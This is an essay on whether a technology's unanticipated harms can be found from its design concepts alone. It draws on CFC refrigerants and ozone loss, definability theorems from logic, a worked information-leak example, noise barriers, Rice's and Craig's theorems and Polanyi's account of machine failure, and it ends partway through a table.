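# Whether the unanticipated harms of a technology can be identified from its design concepts alone

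## The question and the terms it needs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists at General Motors developed around 1930 as refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of refrigerators. More than forty years later, two other chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that shields life on the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation. This was an unanticipated harm, meaning one that those who released the technology had not foreseen. Engineers describe a technology in a limited set of terms, covering what it is for, what its parts do and what it must withstand. Those terms may be enough to find the harms that the designers missed, or finding them may require concepts from elsewhere. How much anyone can claim for a safety review limited to the design's own terms depends on which is true.

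### From refrigerant to ozone loss

In a refrigerator, a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet, and a compressor then makes it condense outside, where it releases the heat. The fluid has to boil at a low temperature. Manufacturers in the 1920s had fewer than ten chemically stable substances that boiled between −50 °C and 0 °C, all of them highly toxic, highly flammable or both. According to a first-person account from General Motors, reprinted by Today in Science History, the staff wrote down "ideal specifications" for a better refrigerant. It had to be non-flammable, non-toxic and non-irritating, and it should not be expensive.

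The company gave the job to the chemist Thomas Midgley. He and his colleague Albert Henne made a series of compounds of carbon, fluorine and other elements. According to Invention & Technology, they tested each for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other properties. The bond between carbon and fluorine looked particularly stable, despite fluorine's bad reputation. Dichlorodifluoromethane, CCl₂F₂, boiled in the right range and was neither flammable nor toxic. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled the gas and blew out a candle with it.

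The developers took safety into account. Midgley suggested that the US Bureau of Mines study the toxicity of dichlorodifluoromethane, and the company chose the compound for commercial use based on the Bureau's results and a preliminary study in another laboratory. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930), in *RI 3013 Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, wrote that the whole purpose of the development had been to reduce "health and explosion hazards" in automatic refrigeration. They also noted that the public would now be exposed to the vapour of an organic fluorine compound for the first time. Their further work was to establish what concentrations and durations of exposure kill animals, and how people respond to concentrations in the safe range. The danger they had in mind was to a person in a room with a leaking appliance.

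In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, looked into what finally becomes of the CFCs in the air. Other researchers had already measured CCl₂F₂ and its relative CCl₃F throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts that roughly matched everything industry had made up to then. Very little had disappeared. Molina and Rowland went through the processes that could remove the rest. Sunlight near the ground does not split the molecules, because they are transparent to the wavelengths that reach so far down. Rain does not wash them out, because they hardly dissolve in water. That leaves slow mixing upward, into the stratosphere. At heights of 20 to 40 km far-ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule, and the atom starts a chain:

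Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules and leave the chlorine atom free to repeat them. Molina and Rowland put the lifetime of the CFCs in the atmosphere at 40 to 150 years. If industry kept emitting them at the same rate, concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Chlorine atoms would then form about as fast as natural sources supplied nitric oxide, which chemists already believed helped to regulate the amount of ozone. Because the CFCs rose slowly through the atmosphere, any effect on ozone would keep growing for some time after someone first observed it.

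Molina and Rowland remarked that the inertness and volatility that made these substances useful also kept them in the air for so long. Stability therefore belongs in both the refrigeration engineer's description of the compound and the atmospheric chemist's, because it helps make the gas safe to have in a kitchen and lets the molecule survive long enough to carry chlorine up to the ozone. A more reactive refrigerant would have done more damage in the kitchen but less to the ozone, since it would have broken down lower in the atmosphere. Checking the properties on the General Motors list more carefully would not have exposed the problem, because the compound had those properties and the harm depended on one of the most useful.

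In 1974 all this was a calculation. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, reports that scientists confirmed it the next year from observations going back to 1957. Rowland, in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), traced the 1985 international convention on the ozone layer and the September 1987 protocol on CFC emissions to the concerns that followed.

### Design concepts, side effects and failures

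A technology's design concepts are the terms people use to state its purpose, parts, operating principle and specification when it is released. For the CFC refrigerant, they include boiling point, flammability, toxicity and cost. An outside concept is a concept that is needed to state, explain or recognise an effect of the technology but is not among its design concepts. The ozone layer and the chain reaction that removes ozone are outside concepts in the CFC case.

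A side effect is an effect outside a technology's purpose, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A technology fails when it does not perform the function its design specifies. Harm can occur without a failure, though people often confuse the two and assume that something must have broken. CFCs cooled refrigerators as intended, and the ozone loss they caused as they spread through the atmosphere was a side effect without any failure.

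Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo (2023), in *Approaching Unanticipated Consequences*, describe two software products that differ on this point. Apple released the AirTag, a small tracking device for belongings, in 2021, and people soon used it for stalking and car theft. The device reported its location, as Apple had designed it to do. By contrast, Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office, had defects that produced false shortfalls in the accounts of local post offices. The Post Office held the people who ran those branches liable for the shortfalls and prosecuted those who did not cover them. Hundreds suffered financial penalties, some went to prison and some took their own lives.

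Horizon also shows why hazard should be distinguished from harm. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, and harm is damage to people or to what they value. A false shortfall was a hazard. Darby and colleagues argue that it need not have ruined anyone, since every sizeable software system has defects. They attribute the harm to the Post Office's conduct and to both organisations' refusal to act on the evidence. An engineer who traced every defect in Horizon would have found the hazard but learned nothing about the prosecution policy, because it was not part of the software.

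### Unintended and unanticipated

Most writing on the subject uses the phrase "unintended consequences", which is too broad. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote of *unanticipated* consequences, by which he meant outcomes of purposive action, good or bad, that the actor had not foreseen. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) explain in *That's important, but* that an unanticipated consequence is always unintended, because nobody can intend what they have not anticipated, but that an unintended consequence can be anticipated. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. The doctor expects the drowsiness but does not intend it.

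Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock, whom Do and colleagues quote, argue that the broader term lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences" of their decisions. Do and colleagues deliberately keep it because they want to include effects that innovators could have foreseen and did not address. That suits a study of researchers' habits. The narrower term is better for this report, since a harm that the designers expected and accepted does not show whether unanticipated harms can be identified from design concepts.

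A harm may be "unanticipated" because people never looked for it, or because they looked but had no concept with which to find it. Not looking is common. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, who thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, because they had no formal process and were under pressure to publish quickly. Twenty interviews in one field cannot give a general rate, but older work also points to causes other than a missing concept. In a 2009 study on which Darby and colleagues rely, Karl-Erik Sveiby and colleagues took from Merton a set of factors that limit what an actor can anticipate. The most common was myopia, in which people focus on the benefit they want and overlook everything else, followed by errors of assessment and then by what the study calls fundamentalism, which concerns the actor's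 values.

The AirTag is weak evidence that design concepts are not enough to identify unanticipated harms. Darby and colleagues call its misuse predictable, and they leave open whether Apple overlooked it or judged it acceptable. No new science is needed to see that a device that reports its position to its owner will also report the position of whatever the owner hides it in. The developers of CFCs, by contrast, looked hard for hazards from the start but could not have found the harm through boiling points and toxicity tests.

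### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim is that the design concepts alone are enough to identify a technology's harms. Its denial is that for at least some technologies they are not, so somebody has to bring in an outside concept. A single clear counterexample is enough to establish the denial, even if design concepts reveal most harms, perhaps nearly all the ordinary ones. The sufficiency claim may also be true in one sense and false in another, because "identify" can mean putting a harm into words, deriving it from the design, or recognising it when it happens.

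The practical consequences of the denial depend on whether the outside concept already exists. If it exists in another discipline, designers can get it by consulting a wider range of advisers. Andrews similarly recommends open discussion among more kinds of participants, who bring more kinds of knowledge, along with projections from what the sciences already understand. If nobody has the concept yet, no panel can supply it, however broad. Whether anyone can reason usefully about harms of that sort is a separate problem.

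CFCs fall on either side of this line, depending on the year. Andrews, following an earlier chronology, dates the confirmation of a stratospheric ozone layer to 1931 and the discovery that it protects life from ultraviolet light to 1934. Research on ozone was older. Rowland (2006) describes early measurements, all taken in the lowest part of the atmosphere, when scientists did not yet fully understand the atmosphere's structure much higher up. So an atmospheric scientist of the early 1930s could probably have told the refrigerator makers that there was ozone overhead, and perhaps that it protected life.

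The same adviser could hardly have told them how chlorine destroys ozone. The studies of ozone-destroying chains that Molina and Rowland cited date from 1971 onward, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone published their paper on chlorine as a possible sink for ozone in 1974, after a conference presentation the year before. When nineteen chemical companies formed a panel on the ecology of fluorocarbons in 1972, as Andrews relates, the idea they needed would not be published for another year or two. Consulting outside experts therefore had little chance of revealing the harm in 1930, but a fair chance by 1973. Even in 1974 the outside discipline's knowledge was incomplete, and Molina and Rowland, who based their calculations on gas-phase reactions, admitted that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere.

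### What counts as a design concept

The sufficiency claim cannot be tested until it is clear which concepts belong to the design. Refrigeration engineers now routinely check how a compound affects ozone, so ozone depletion is among the design concepts of a refrigerant released today, and those concepts do reveal the harm. A defender of the sufficiency claim could cite this practice, but it does not show that the harm could have been identified from the design concepts of the refrigerant released in 1930.

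Let D be the set of design concepts on the day a technology is released. The sufficiency claim is that D is enough to identify every harm of the technology. If a defender may add to D whatever concepts later discoveries bring to light, the claim becomes that, for every harm anyone discovers, D plus some new concepts is enough to identify it. No discovery could refute this revised claim, because each one supplies the missing concept. Undiscovered harms cannot refute it either, because nobody can cite them. The revised claim therefore gives no guidance to someone who has to decide today whether the available terms are enough.

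To fix the set of design concepts, this report counts only those that appear in the technology's specification, patents or hazard records as they stood at release. The refrigerant has all three. The specification is the General Motors list. The patent, which ASHRAE's *air conditioning and refrigerating patents* describes as the basic one on making CFC refrigerants, was filed on April 5, 1930 and granted in 1933. The hazard record is the Bureau of Mines report of May 1930.

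*Manufacture of aliphatic fluoro compounds*, the patent by Midgley, Henne and McNary, describes how to replace chlorine atoms in carbon tetrachloride with fluorine, using antimony trifluoride and a catalyst, and how to draw off the wanted product by holding a condenser close to its vapour pressure curve. It already contains two of the words that matter in 1974, "chlorine" and "catalyst". But in the patent the catalyst is antimony pentachloride in a heated vessel, and the chlorine is what the process removes from carbon tetrachloride. Ozone and far-ultraviolet light play no part in the process. The test therefore has to consider the role a term has in the record, because matching words is not enough.

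A critic can bias the test as easily as a defender can, in the critic's case by making the set of concepts too small. The patent is about manufacture, so if it were the only record that counted, toxicity might count as an outside concept, and the sufficiency claim would fail on a weak counterexample. The test should therefore include the hazard records. They draw on toxicology, which is not part of refrigeration engineering, so they supply more concepts than the machine and its working fluid would. The set must also include ordinary language, logic and arithmetic, because nobody could read the records without them.

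A drawback of the test is that designers know more than they write down. Midgley and Henne surely knew a good deal of general chemistry that appears in none of the three records, and a strict reading leaves it out. Any reconstruction of their knowledge made after 1974 would tend to credit them with whatever turned out that year to be relevant, and the set would start growing again. It is fair to include unwritten knowledge if other documents from the time of release show that the designers had it, but not if the only evidence is that they should have had it.

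## Stating a harm and deriving it from the design

Identifying a harm can mean any of five things. A person can state the harm, in words or symbols that pick it out; derive it, by working out from the design and its surroundings that it would happen; notice it in evidence; attribute it to the technology rather than to another cause; or judge it harmful. Someone can do one of these without the others. Molina and Rowland derived the loss of ozone before observations confirmed it. Anyone who could describe an AirTag could have stated that a stalker might use one. In the Horizon case, everyone noticed the shortfalls, but the Post Office attributed them to the people who ran the branches.

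If design concepts alone are enough to identify a technology's unanticipated harms, they must be able to express every harm, and somebody must be able to derive each harm from the design. Stating and deriving a harm can both happen before release, and logic has exact results about them. Evidence raises separate problems. For example, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that some evidence can be found only by using a rival theory. Judging an effect harmful also involves values.

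### When a vocabulary fixes a harm

A harm is definable in a set of terms if those terms fix it, meaning that two situations that agree on every term must also agree on the harm. The lengths of a rectangle's sides, for example, fix its area but not its colour. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) illustrates it with the claims that our physical state fixes our mental state and that the facts of a situation fix its moral character.

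Two situations are enough to show that a vocabulary does not determine a harm, if they agree on every term in the vocabulary but differ on the harm. Both must also be consistent with the background theory, because an impossible situation cannot serve as a counterexample. The Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described this method in 1900. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it works in any system of interpretation that is not highly contrived.

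Two planets could have the same refrigerators and CFC refrigerant even if only one had an ozone layer. The whole General Motors list and every result in the Bureau of Mines report would be the same on both, but only the planet with an ozone layer could lose ozone. The design concepts of 1930 therefore do not determine whether the harm occurs.

For the sufficiency claim, the background theory has to be the one in the design record, because the question is what the designers could have derived from that record. The 1930 record does not exclude a planet without ozone. A critic could object that there is only one Earth, and it has an ozone layer. If the background theory included every fact about Earth, it would rule out the second planet, and there would be no pair to compare. Van Benthem raises a similar doubt about the whole approach, since the logical results depend on a specified theory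 while many philosophical discussions concern a single world.

Padoa's method can only show that a term is *not* definable. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order languages, which can speak of all or some objects but not of all or some properties of objects. Let L be the vocabulary, T the background theory and P the new term. Suppose that any two situations in which T is true, and which agree on L, also agree on P. Then there is a formula φ, written only in L, such that T implies

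∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

An object has the property P exactly when it satisfies φ. For a first-order theory, then, either the harm can be defined in the vocabulary or some pair of situations shows that it cannot.

That definition may be useless because, as van Benthem points out, it can be too unwieldy for humans to get at. He also mentions non-classical logics in which Beth's theorem fails, so a vocabulary can fix something that it cannot define.

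He reports a related theorem about questions that applies directly to safety checklists. Suppose a reviewer has background information R and correct answers to every question that the design terms P allow. Those answers settle a further question Q, such as whether a particular harm will occur, exactly when R implies Q ↔ α(P) for some first-order formula α in the design terms. If no such formula exists, the reviewer can complete the checklist perfectly and still not know whether the harm will occur.

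Even when a harm cannot be defined in terms of the design concepts, those concepts may still bear on it. Van Benthem treats correlation as an intermediate case, between determining a harm completely and having no bearing on it. He leaves open whether Beth's theorem has a version that tolerates exceptions. A refrigerant's stability does not determine its effect on ozone, but it was a reason to ask where the gas would go, even for someone who had never heard of the ozone layer.

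### A leak that correlation misses

An essay on AI alignment research, *Why Agent Foundations?*, describes engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They design it so that its emissions have zero correlation with those signals. An adversary later recovers information from the emissions using fourth-order statistics, which correlation does not capture. A small numerical example shows exactly what the engineers' concept of correlation misses.

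Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let Y be a signal that an eavesdropper can pick up. The design measures leakage only by the means, variances and correlation of X and Y. In case one, Y = X². In case two, Y has the same distribution but is independent of X.

In case one Y equals 1 when X is −1 or 1, and 0 when X is 0. In both cases, then, Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Writing E for the mean:

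E[X] = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0

Var(X) = (1 + 0 + 1)/3 − 0² = 2/3

E[Y] = 2/3

Var(Y) = 2/3 − (2/3)² = 2/9

Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it is zero whenever the covariance is zero. In case one XY = X³, and

Cov(X, Y) = E[X³] − E[X]·E[Y] = (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 − 0 × 2/3 = 0.

In case two the covariance is zero because X and Y are independent. The two cases agree on everything the design measures.

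Mutual information, a quantity from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the same in both directions, so

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. In both cases

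H(Y) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits.

In case one, X determines Y, so H(Y|X) = 0 and the mutual information is about 0.918 bits. In case two, knowing X tells us nothing about Y, so H(Y|X) = H(Y) and the mutual information is 0.

An eavesdropper who hears nothing guesses X correctly with probability 1/3. In case one, Y = 0 determines X, and Y = 1 leaves two equally likely values, so an eavesdropper who hears Y guesses correctly with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

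| | Case one: Y = X² | Case two: Y independent of X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of X | 0 and 2/3 | 0 and 2/3 |
| Mean and variance of Y | 2/3 and 2/9 | 2/3 and 2/9 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | about 0.918 bits | 0 bits |
| Eavesdropper's chance of guessing X | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Padoa's method requires a pair of cases like this one. Any formula that uses only the means, variances and correlation of X and Y has the same value in both cases, so no such formula can express the leak.

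Adding the covariance of X² with Y as an extra term would distinguish the cases, since it is 2/3 − 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 in case one and 0 in case two. But that term would miss other leaks. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, and then no statistical method can recover anything about X from Y. *Why Agent Foundations?* uses "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that holds up in this way however hard someone tries to exploit it. Zero mutual information rules out leaks only through the signal Y, so a device with no radio leak may still leak its secret through another channel.

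Whether correlation suffices also depends on the background theory. If X and Y are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, then their correlation ρ fixes the mutual information:

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

An engineer who assumes that signals are normally distributed can therefore define leakage with the terms on the list. In the example, the assumption is false because X takes only three values. The terms are inadequate without this assumption, which the engineer may never have written down.

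A defender of sufficiency can fairly object that the list of measures is artificially short. If the design record contained the joint probabilities of X and Y, mutual information would be definable, because its formula uses only probabilities and arithmetic. The example proves that a vocabulary can fall short and shows how to detect this, but it gives no evidence of how often this happens in real design records. A missing concept also doesn't always mean that a design is harmful. The security of the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key used only once, was intuitively obvious long before anyone could prove it, according to the essay.

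### Harms the terms could state

Designers may be unable to derive a harm even when their vocabulary can state it. The logician Richard Montague described the ideal case in his analysis of determinism, which van Benthem summarises. In a sense that goes back to Laplace, a theory is deterministic if any two histories it allows that have the same total state at one time also have the same total state at every later time. When the theory is first-order, Beth's theorem turns this into an explicit formula for the later state. Montague also saw that a later state can depend on an earlier one without any formula for calculating it. Designers are even further from the ideal case, because a design record covers only a device and some of its surroundings, never the total state.

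Design can be treated as a mapping between a high-level and a low-level description. The high-level description gives the purpose, such as quiet behind a wall. The low-level description gives the physical arrangement of wall, ground and air. Let A be the function that takes each arrangement to its actual high-level result. A designer who wants the result h has only a model of that function, A*, and so picks an arrangement *l* for which A*(*l*) = h. Even if the builders put up *l* exactly as drawn, the result is A(*l*), which can differ from h where the model is wrong.

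Noise barriers are a real case. A wall beside a road casts a sound shadow, a region that sound reaches only by bending round the top edge. Rasmussen (1996), in *Sound propagation over screened ground under upwind conditions*, noted that the theory of a simple screen was well advanced for still, homogeneous air. In such air the speed of sound c is constant, and the pressure p of a tone with angular frequency ω obeys

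∇²p + (ω/c)² p = 0,

where ∇²p measures how the pressure curves in space. Outdoors the wind usually blows faster higher up, so sound that travels downwind moves faster aloft than near the ground. The upper part of each wave gets ahead, and the wave tilts downward. Rasmussen allowed for this by replacing the constant c with c₀(1 + gz), where z is the height, c₀ the speed at ground level and g the rate of change. Setting g to zero gives back the theory for still air.

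The wall strengthens the bending by forcing the wind up and over it. Rasmussen measured higher wind speeds above the screen than on either side. Salomons (1999), in *Reduction of the performance of a noise screen*, computed sound levels downwind of a screen and compared them with wind-tunnel measurements. Near the edge of the shadow, calculations that ignored the wind gradients caused by the screen gave levels up to 10 decibels too low, a factor of ten in sound power. Calculations that included the gradients agreed reasonably well with the measurements. The gradients also made the shadow considerably smaller, and Salomons suggested "vented" screens to suppress the gradients.

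Rasmussen's own calculation combined the theory of a screen without wind with the theory of wind without a screen. In a 1:25 scale model, with a screen equivalent to one 2.5 metres high, it reproduced the general trend for sound travelling upwind but did poorly downwind. He then left out the screen and kept only the wind profile measured above it, with the wind set to zero below the screen's top. This roughly matched the measurements, and he concluded that downwind the profile could matter as much as the screen.

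None of this required a new concept. According to Acoustics Today (2006), George Stokes suggested in 1857 that wind which grows stronger with height bends sound, and Osborne Reynolds set out to test the idea by experiment in 1874. The barrier equations included the speed of sound from the start, but mistakenly treated it as a constant when it varies. "Wind" and "height" are ordinary words, and anyone could have stated the harm as more noise at a house than the designer had promised.

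The case has two weaknesses as an example of unanticipated harm. First, a barrier that blocks less noise than its designer calculated has failed at its function, so the extra noise is not a side effect. Second, Salomons found a loss of protection near the edge of the shadow, which does not mean that people behind a wall hear more noise than they would without one.

### Consequences that are hard to work out

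The barrier calculations used a wrong model of the air, but consequences can stay hidden even when the rules are complete and correct. The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

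The rules of Conway's Game of Life contain nothing about movement, yet one arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears in the same shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Conway knew all the rules, having written them, but he wrongly conjectured that no finite starting pattern could grow without limit. He offered a $50 prize to anyone who settled the question, and before the end of the year Bill Gosper and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found a pattern that produces a new glider every 30 steps, forever.

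Gliders can still be defined in the terms of the Game of Life. The definition needs only cells, steps and a shift of position, and if two grids match in every cell at every step, their gliders are in the same places. The new word helps people spot the pattern and think about what it will do. Gosper's group could build a machine that fires gliders because they could treat a glider as one thing. So even when people don't need a concept to state an effect, having the concept can determine whether anyone derives it.

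In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general method can derive the effects of computer programs. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property.

If the harm is that a program prints a secret, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the harm will occur. For any program P and input w, we can write a program Q that runs P on w, discards P's output, and then prints the secret. Q prints the secret exactly when P eventually stops on w, so an algorithm that could detect the harm in every program could also determine whether P stops. But no algorithm can do that for every program and input, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

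Rice's theorem implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it prints the secret, but engineers can still prove that a particular program never does. The theorem also gives little support to the view that designers need outside concepts, because the text of Q describes Q completely and "prints the secret" is easy to state. The limit applies to every algorithm, whatever concepts its author used, so a richer vocabulary does not remove it.

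The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, but a real device with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs by fixed rules without outside input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself, so a checker can follow every possible run until it repeats. A Game of Life on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges join up has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, which a laptop can go through almost at once. A 16 × 16 grid has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. By treating many states together, engineers can exhaustively check systems with far too many states to list. Someone still has to specify which harm to look for, and the check covers only the surroundings included in the model.

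### Craig's theorem as a defence of sufficiency

The best defence of the sufficiency claim comes from a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953. In *The road to two theorems of logic*, Craig (2008) recalled that it grew out of work on how to axiomatise the part of a theory that uses only some of its vocabulary. Applied to design, the theorem concerns a richer theory S, which contains both design terms and outside terms. If a computer can list the theorems of S, it can also strike out every theorem that contains an outside term, leaving everything that S implies in design terms alone. Craig showed that the remaining theorems follow from axioms stated only in design terms, and that there is a mechanical test for whether a given sentence is one of these axioms.

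In *Craig's Theorem*, Ketland sets out the proof, which lists the remaining theorems as F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The list alone gives no test for membership, because someone who has read a million entries without finding a sentence cannot tell whether it will appear later. Craig replaces each F(n) with n + 1 copies of itself joined by "and", which leaves the content unchanged. One can then test a sentence by counting the copies, subtracting one to get n, working out F(n) and checking that each copy matches it.

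This is a strong result for the defender. Suppose that a chemist, reasoning about short-lived intermediate molecules, predicts that a certain refrigerant will turn toxic on contact with hot copper. The prediction can be stated using only the terms for refrigerant, toxicity, heat and copper, so it also follows from Craig's axioms, which contain no terms for the intermediates. In general, if an outside theory predicts a harm that can be stated in design terms, a theory in design terms alone predicts it as well. The outside concepts then look like a convenience that designers could in principle do without.

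Philosophers of science have had this argument before, about observation terms rather than design terms. The early logical empiricists hoped to translate every meaningful empirical sentence into a language of observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* treats Rudolf Carnap's acceptance of theoretical terms as a rejection of that programme. Craig's method still offered a way to eliminate theoretical terms after the programme failed, because it doesn't require translating them. According to Ketland, few philosophers adopted it.

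Some of their objections matter less here than others. One is that Craig's axioms are absurdly complicated, but a complicated axiom would still be useful if it showed that a refrigerant was poisonous. Hilary Putnam doubted that anyone can separate observation terms from theoretical ones, since people use "red" to describe blood cells too small to see. This doubt applies less to design terms, because dated documents establish which terms count as design terms.

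The serious objection is that nobody can construct the reduced theory without already having the original theory S, because the procedure starts from a list of S's theorems. A refrigerator company in 1930 could not have removed the atmospheric chemistry of 1974 from a theory that did not yet exist. Craig's theorem guarantees that there are axioms in design terms that predict the harm, but it gives the designer no way to find them except through the outside concepts they were supposed to replace.

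The axioms also explain nothing. The philosopher Hartry Field called the method "bizarre trickery" because it does not account for anything by means of a few basic principles. Carl Hempel noted that scientists also reason inductively, and that removing theoretical terms may change which observations support which predictions. That loss would hinder anyone looking for new harms. A bare list of facts about refrigerants, for example, would have given Molina and Rowland no reason to investigate what happened to CFCs in the stratosphere.

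Craig's axioms also do not always capture everything the richer theory implies about the things the design terms describe. A situation can satisfy every sentence of the reduced theory even though the richer theory excludes it. Van Benthem gives the example of the natural numbers under the relation "less than". He adds a new predicate A and stipulates that some numbers have A but that there is no smallest one. Every sentence about "less than" alone that follows from this richer theory is true of the ordinary natural numbers. The theory nevertheless rules them out, because any non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. This can happen only in infinite structures and is unlikely to trouble an engineer.

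None of this helps with harms that cannot be stated in the design terms. The procedure discards every theorem that contains an outside term, including "chlorine from refrigerants removes ozone". If an engineer applied the procedure to a full theory of the leaking device, with mutual information as the outside term, the remaining theorems would give only the means, the variances and a correlation of zero, which are the same for the device that leaks nothing.

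## Polanyi's argument that a design cannot explain its own failures

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that a machine's design explains how it works but can never explain why it fails, so anyone who wants the cause of a failure has to study the physics and chemistry of the parts. If he was right, and if physics and chemistry lie outside the design, then design concepts alone are not enough to identify even a harm as ordinary as a boiler explosion.

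Polanyi made this argument in his lecture *Rules of Rightness* at the University of Chicago on February 4, 1954. Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, traces it back to a 1952 lecture on living beings and forward to Polanyi's book *Personal Knowledge* (1958).

### Why a patent leaves out the burst boiler

Polanyi begins by arguing that people can identify an object as a machine only if they believe that it works, and therefore suppose that it serves some purpose, their own or someone else's. Understanding the machine means knowing what its parts do and how they act on one another to achieve that purpose. Polanyi calls this the machine's operational principle, which an inventor sets down in a patent.

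An inventor wants a patent to cover every version of the machine, whatever its size or material. A good patent therefore leaves out the physical and chemical details of any particular machine, unless the operating principle depends on them. Polanyi compares such a patent to a rule of algebra, which holds for whatever numbers the letters stand for.

An operational principle explains only how a machine succeeds. A boiler holds steam under pressure, and a crankshaft turns the back-and-forth motion of a piston into rotation. When the boiler bursts or the crankshaft snaps, Polanyi says, they "behave against the rules laid down for them". The patent defines the machine by those rules, so he concludes that nobody can learn from it how the machine might fail. A scientifically trained engineer may still find the cause by looking for strains that break the material or corrosion that wears it away.

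The conclusion rests on a more general premise, that rules can explain only what conforms to them. Polanyi applied this to logic and law as well as machines. Logic can explain why an inference is valid, but a mistaken inference needs a psychological explanation. Similarly, the law accounts for a correct judgment but not for a judicial error, which comes from a cause such as personal bias.

A short calculation shows what the engineer adds in the case of the boiler. In a thin-walled cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, steam at a pressure p above that of the outside air puts the metal around the circumference under a stress of

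σ = pr/t.

Suppose a boiler has a radius of 0.5 metres, a wall 10 millimetres thick and a pressure of 1 megapascal, about ten times that of the atmosphere. The stress in the wall is 1 × 0.5/0.01 = 50 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel begins to stretch permanently at roughly 250 megapascals, so the wall holds easily. If corrosion thins the wall to 2 millimetres, the stress rises to 250 megapascals and the steel begins to stretch permanently. The operational principle, that the boiler holds the steam, includes neither the thickness of the wall nor the strength of the steel.

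### Why physics alone cannot identify a breakdown

Polanyi denied that the physicist knows more than the inventor just because physics covers the boiler both before and after it bursts. Suppose someone finds a machine of unknown purpose and maps it exactly, down to the chemistry of every part. From the map they could predict every configuration the machine would take in a wide range of circumstances, but they could not tell proper operation from disastrous breakdown until they had guessed what the machine was for and how it was supposed to work. A clockmaker can use physical measurements of a pendulum only because the clockmaker already knows that the pendulum controls the speed of the clock.

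Some pressure vessels have a rupture disc, a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents out before the vessel bursts. A disc that bursts at that pressure has worked, whereas a vessel has failed if its wall bursts, even though both events consist of metal tearing under pressure.

Padoa's method gives the same result. Two physically identical plates can serve different purposes, one as a rupture disc and the other as part of a wall. If both burst at the same pressure, only the plate in the wall has failed, so failure cannot be defined in terms of the plate's physics. Agler, in *What Engineers Can Do but Physicists Can't*, draws a similar conclusion from Polanyi's view. If people made and used one object, while cosmic chance produced an identical one in a world without intelligent life, a physicist using only physics would find no difference between them. An engineer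 could identify the first as a machine and explain how it worked and what it was for.

A physicalist could answer that the plates' purposes are physical facts about their designers' brains, so a description that included those brains would differ between the two plates. This may be an adequate defense of physicalism, but it is little use to a boiler inspector, who learns each plate's purpose from the drawings.

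We therefore need concepts of purpose to identify an event as a failure, and concepts of physics and chemistry to explain it. Harm can be identified without concepts of purpose. Steam that scalds a stoker is harmful whatever the boiler was for, and someone with a complete physical description of the boiler could foresee the scalding without knowing the boiler's purpose. Polanyi makes a small concession to this point when he says that a carter who has to move a machine will be interested in its weight and fragility for their own sake.

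Polanyi later described a machine as subject to dual control, a term Agler finds in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Agler lists that book among the works in which Polanyi repeated that only physics and chemistry can explain why a machine failed. In his 1968 article *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi explained that a machine's design harnesses physical and chemical processes by restricting them. Physicists call such a restriction a boundary condition. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, for example, he chose the angle, because the laws of mechanics did not fix it. When a machine breaks down, the same natural forces act without the restriction, as when the steam pressure that drives a piston tears the boiler apart.

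### Rasmussen's levels

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, turned Polanyi's distinction into a practical tool. In *Coping with complexity*, Rasmussen and Lind (1981) considered control rooms where operators face thousands of instruments and, during a disturbance, hundreds of alarms. They proposed that computers should present a plant at several levels of abstraction, from its purpose down to its material. The table applies their five levels to the boiler.

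| Level | What it describes | The boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The system's objectives | Supply an engine with steam at 1 megapascal |
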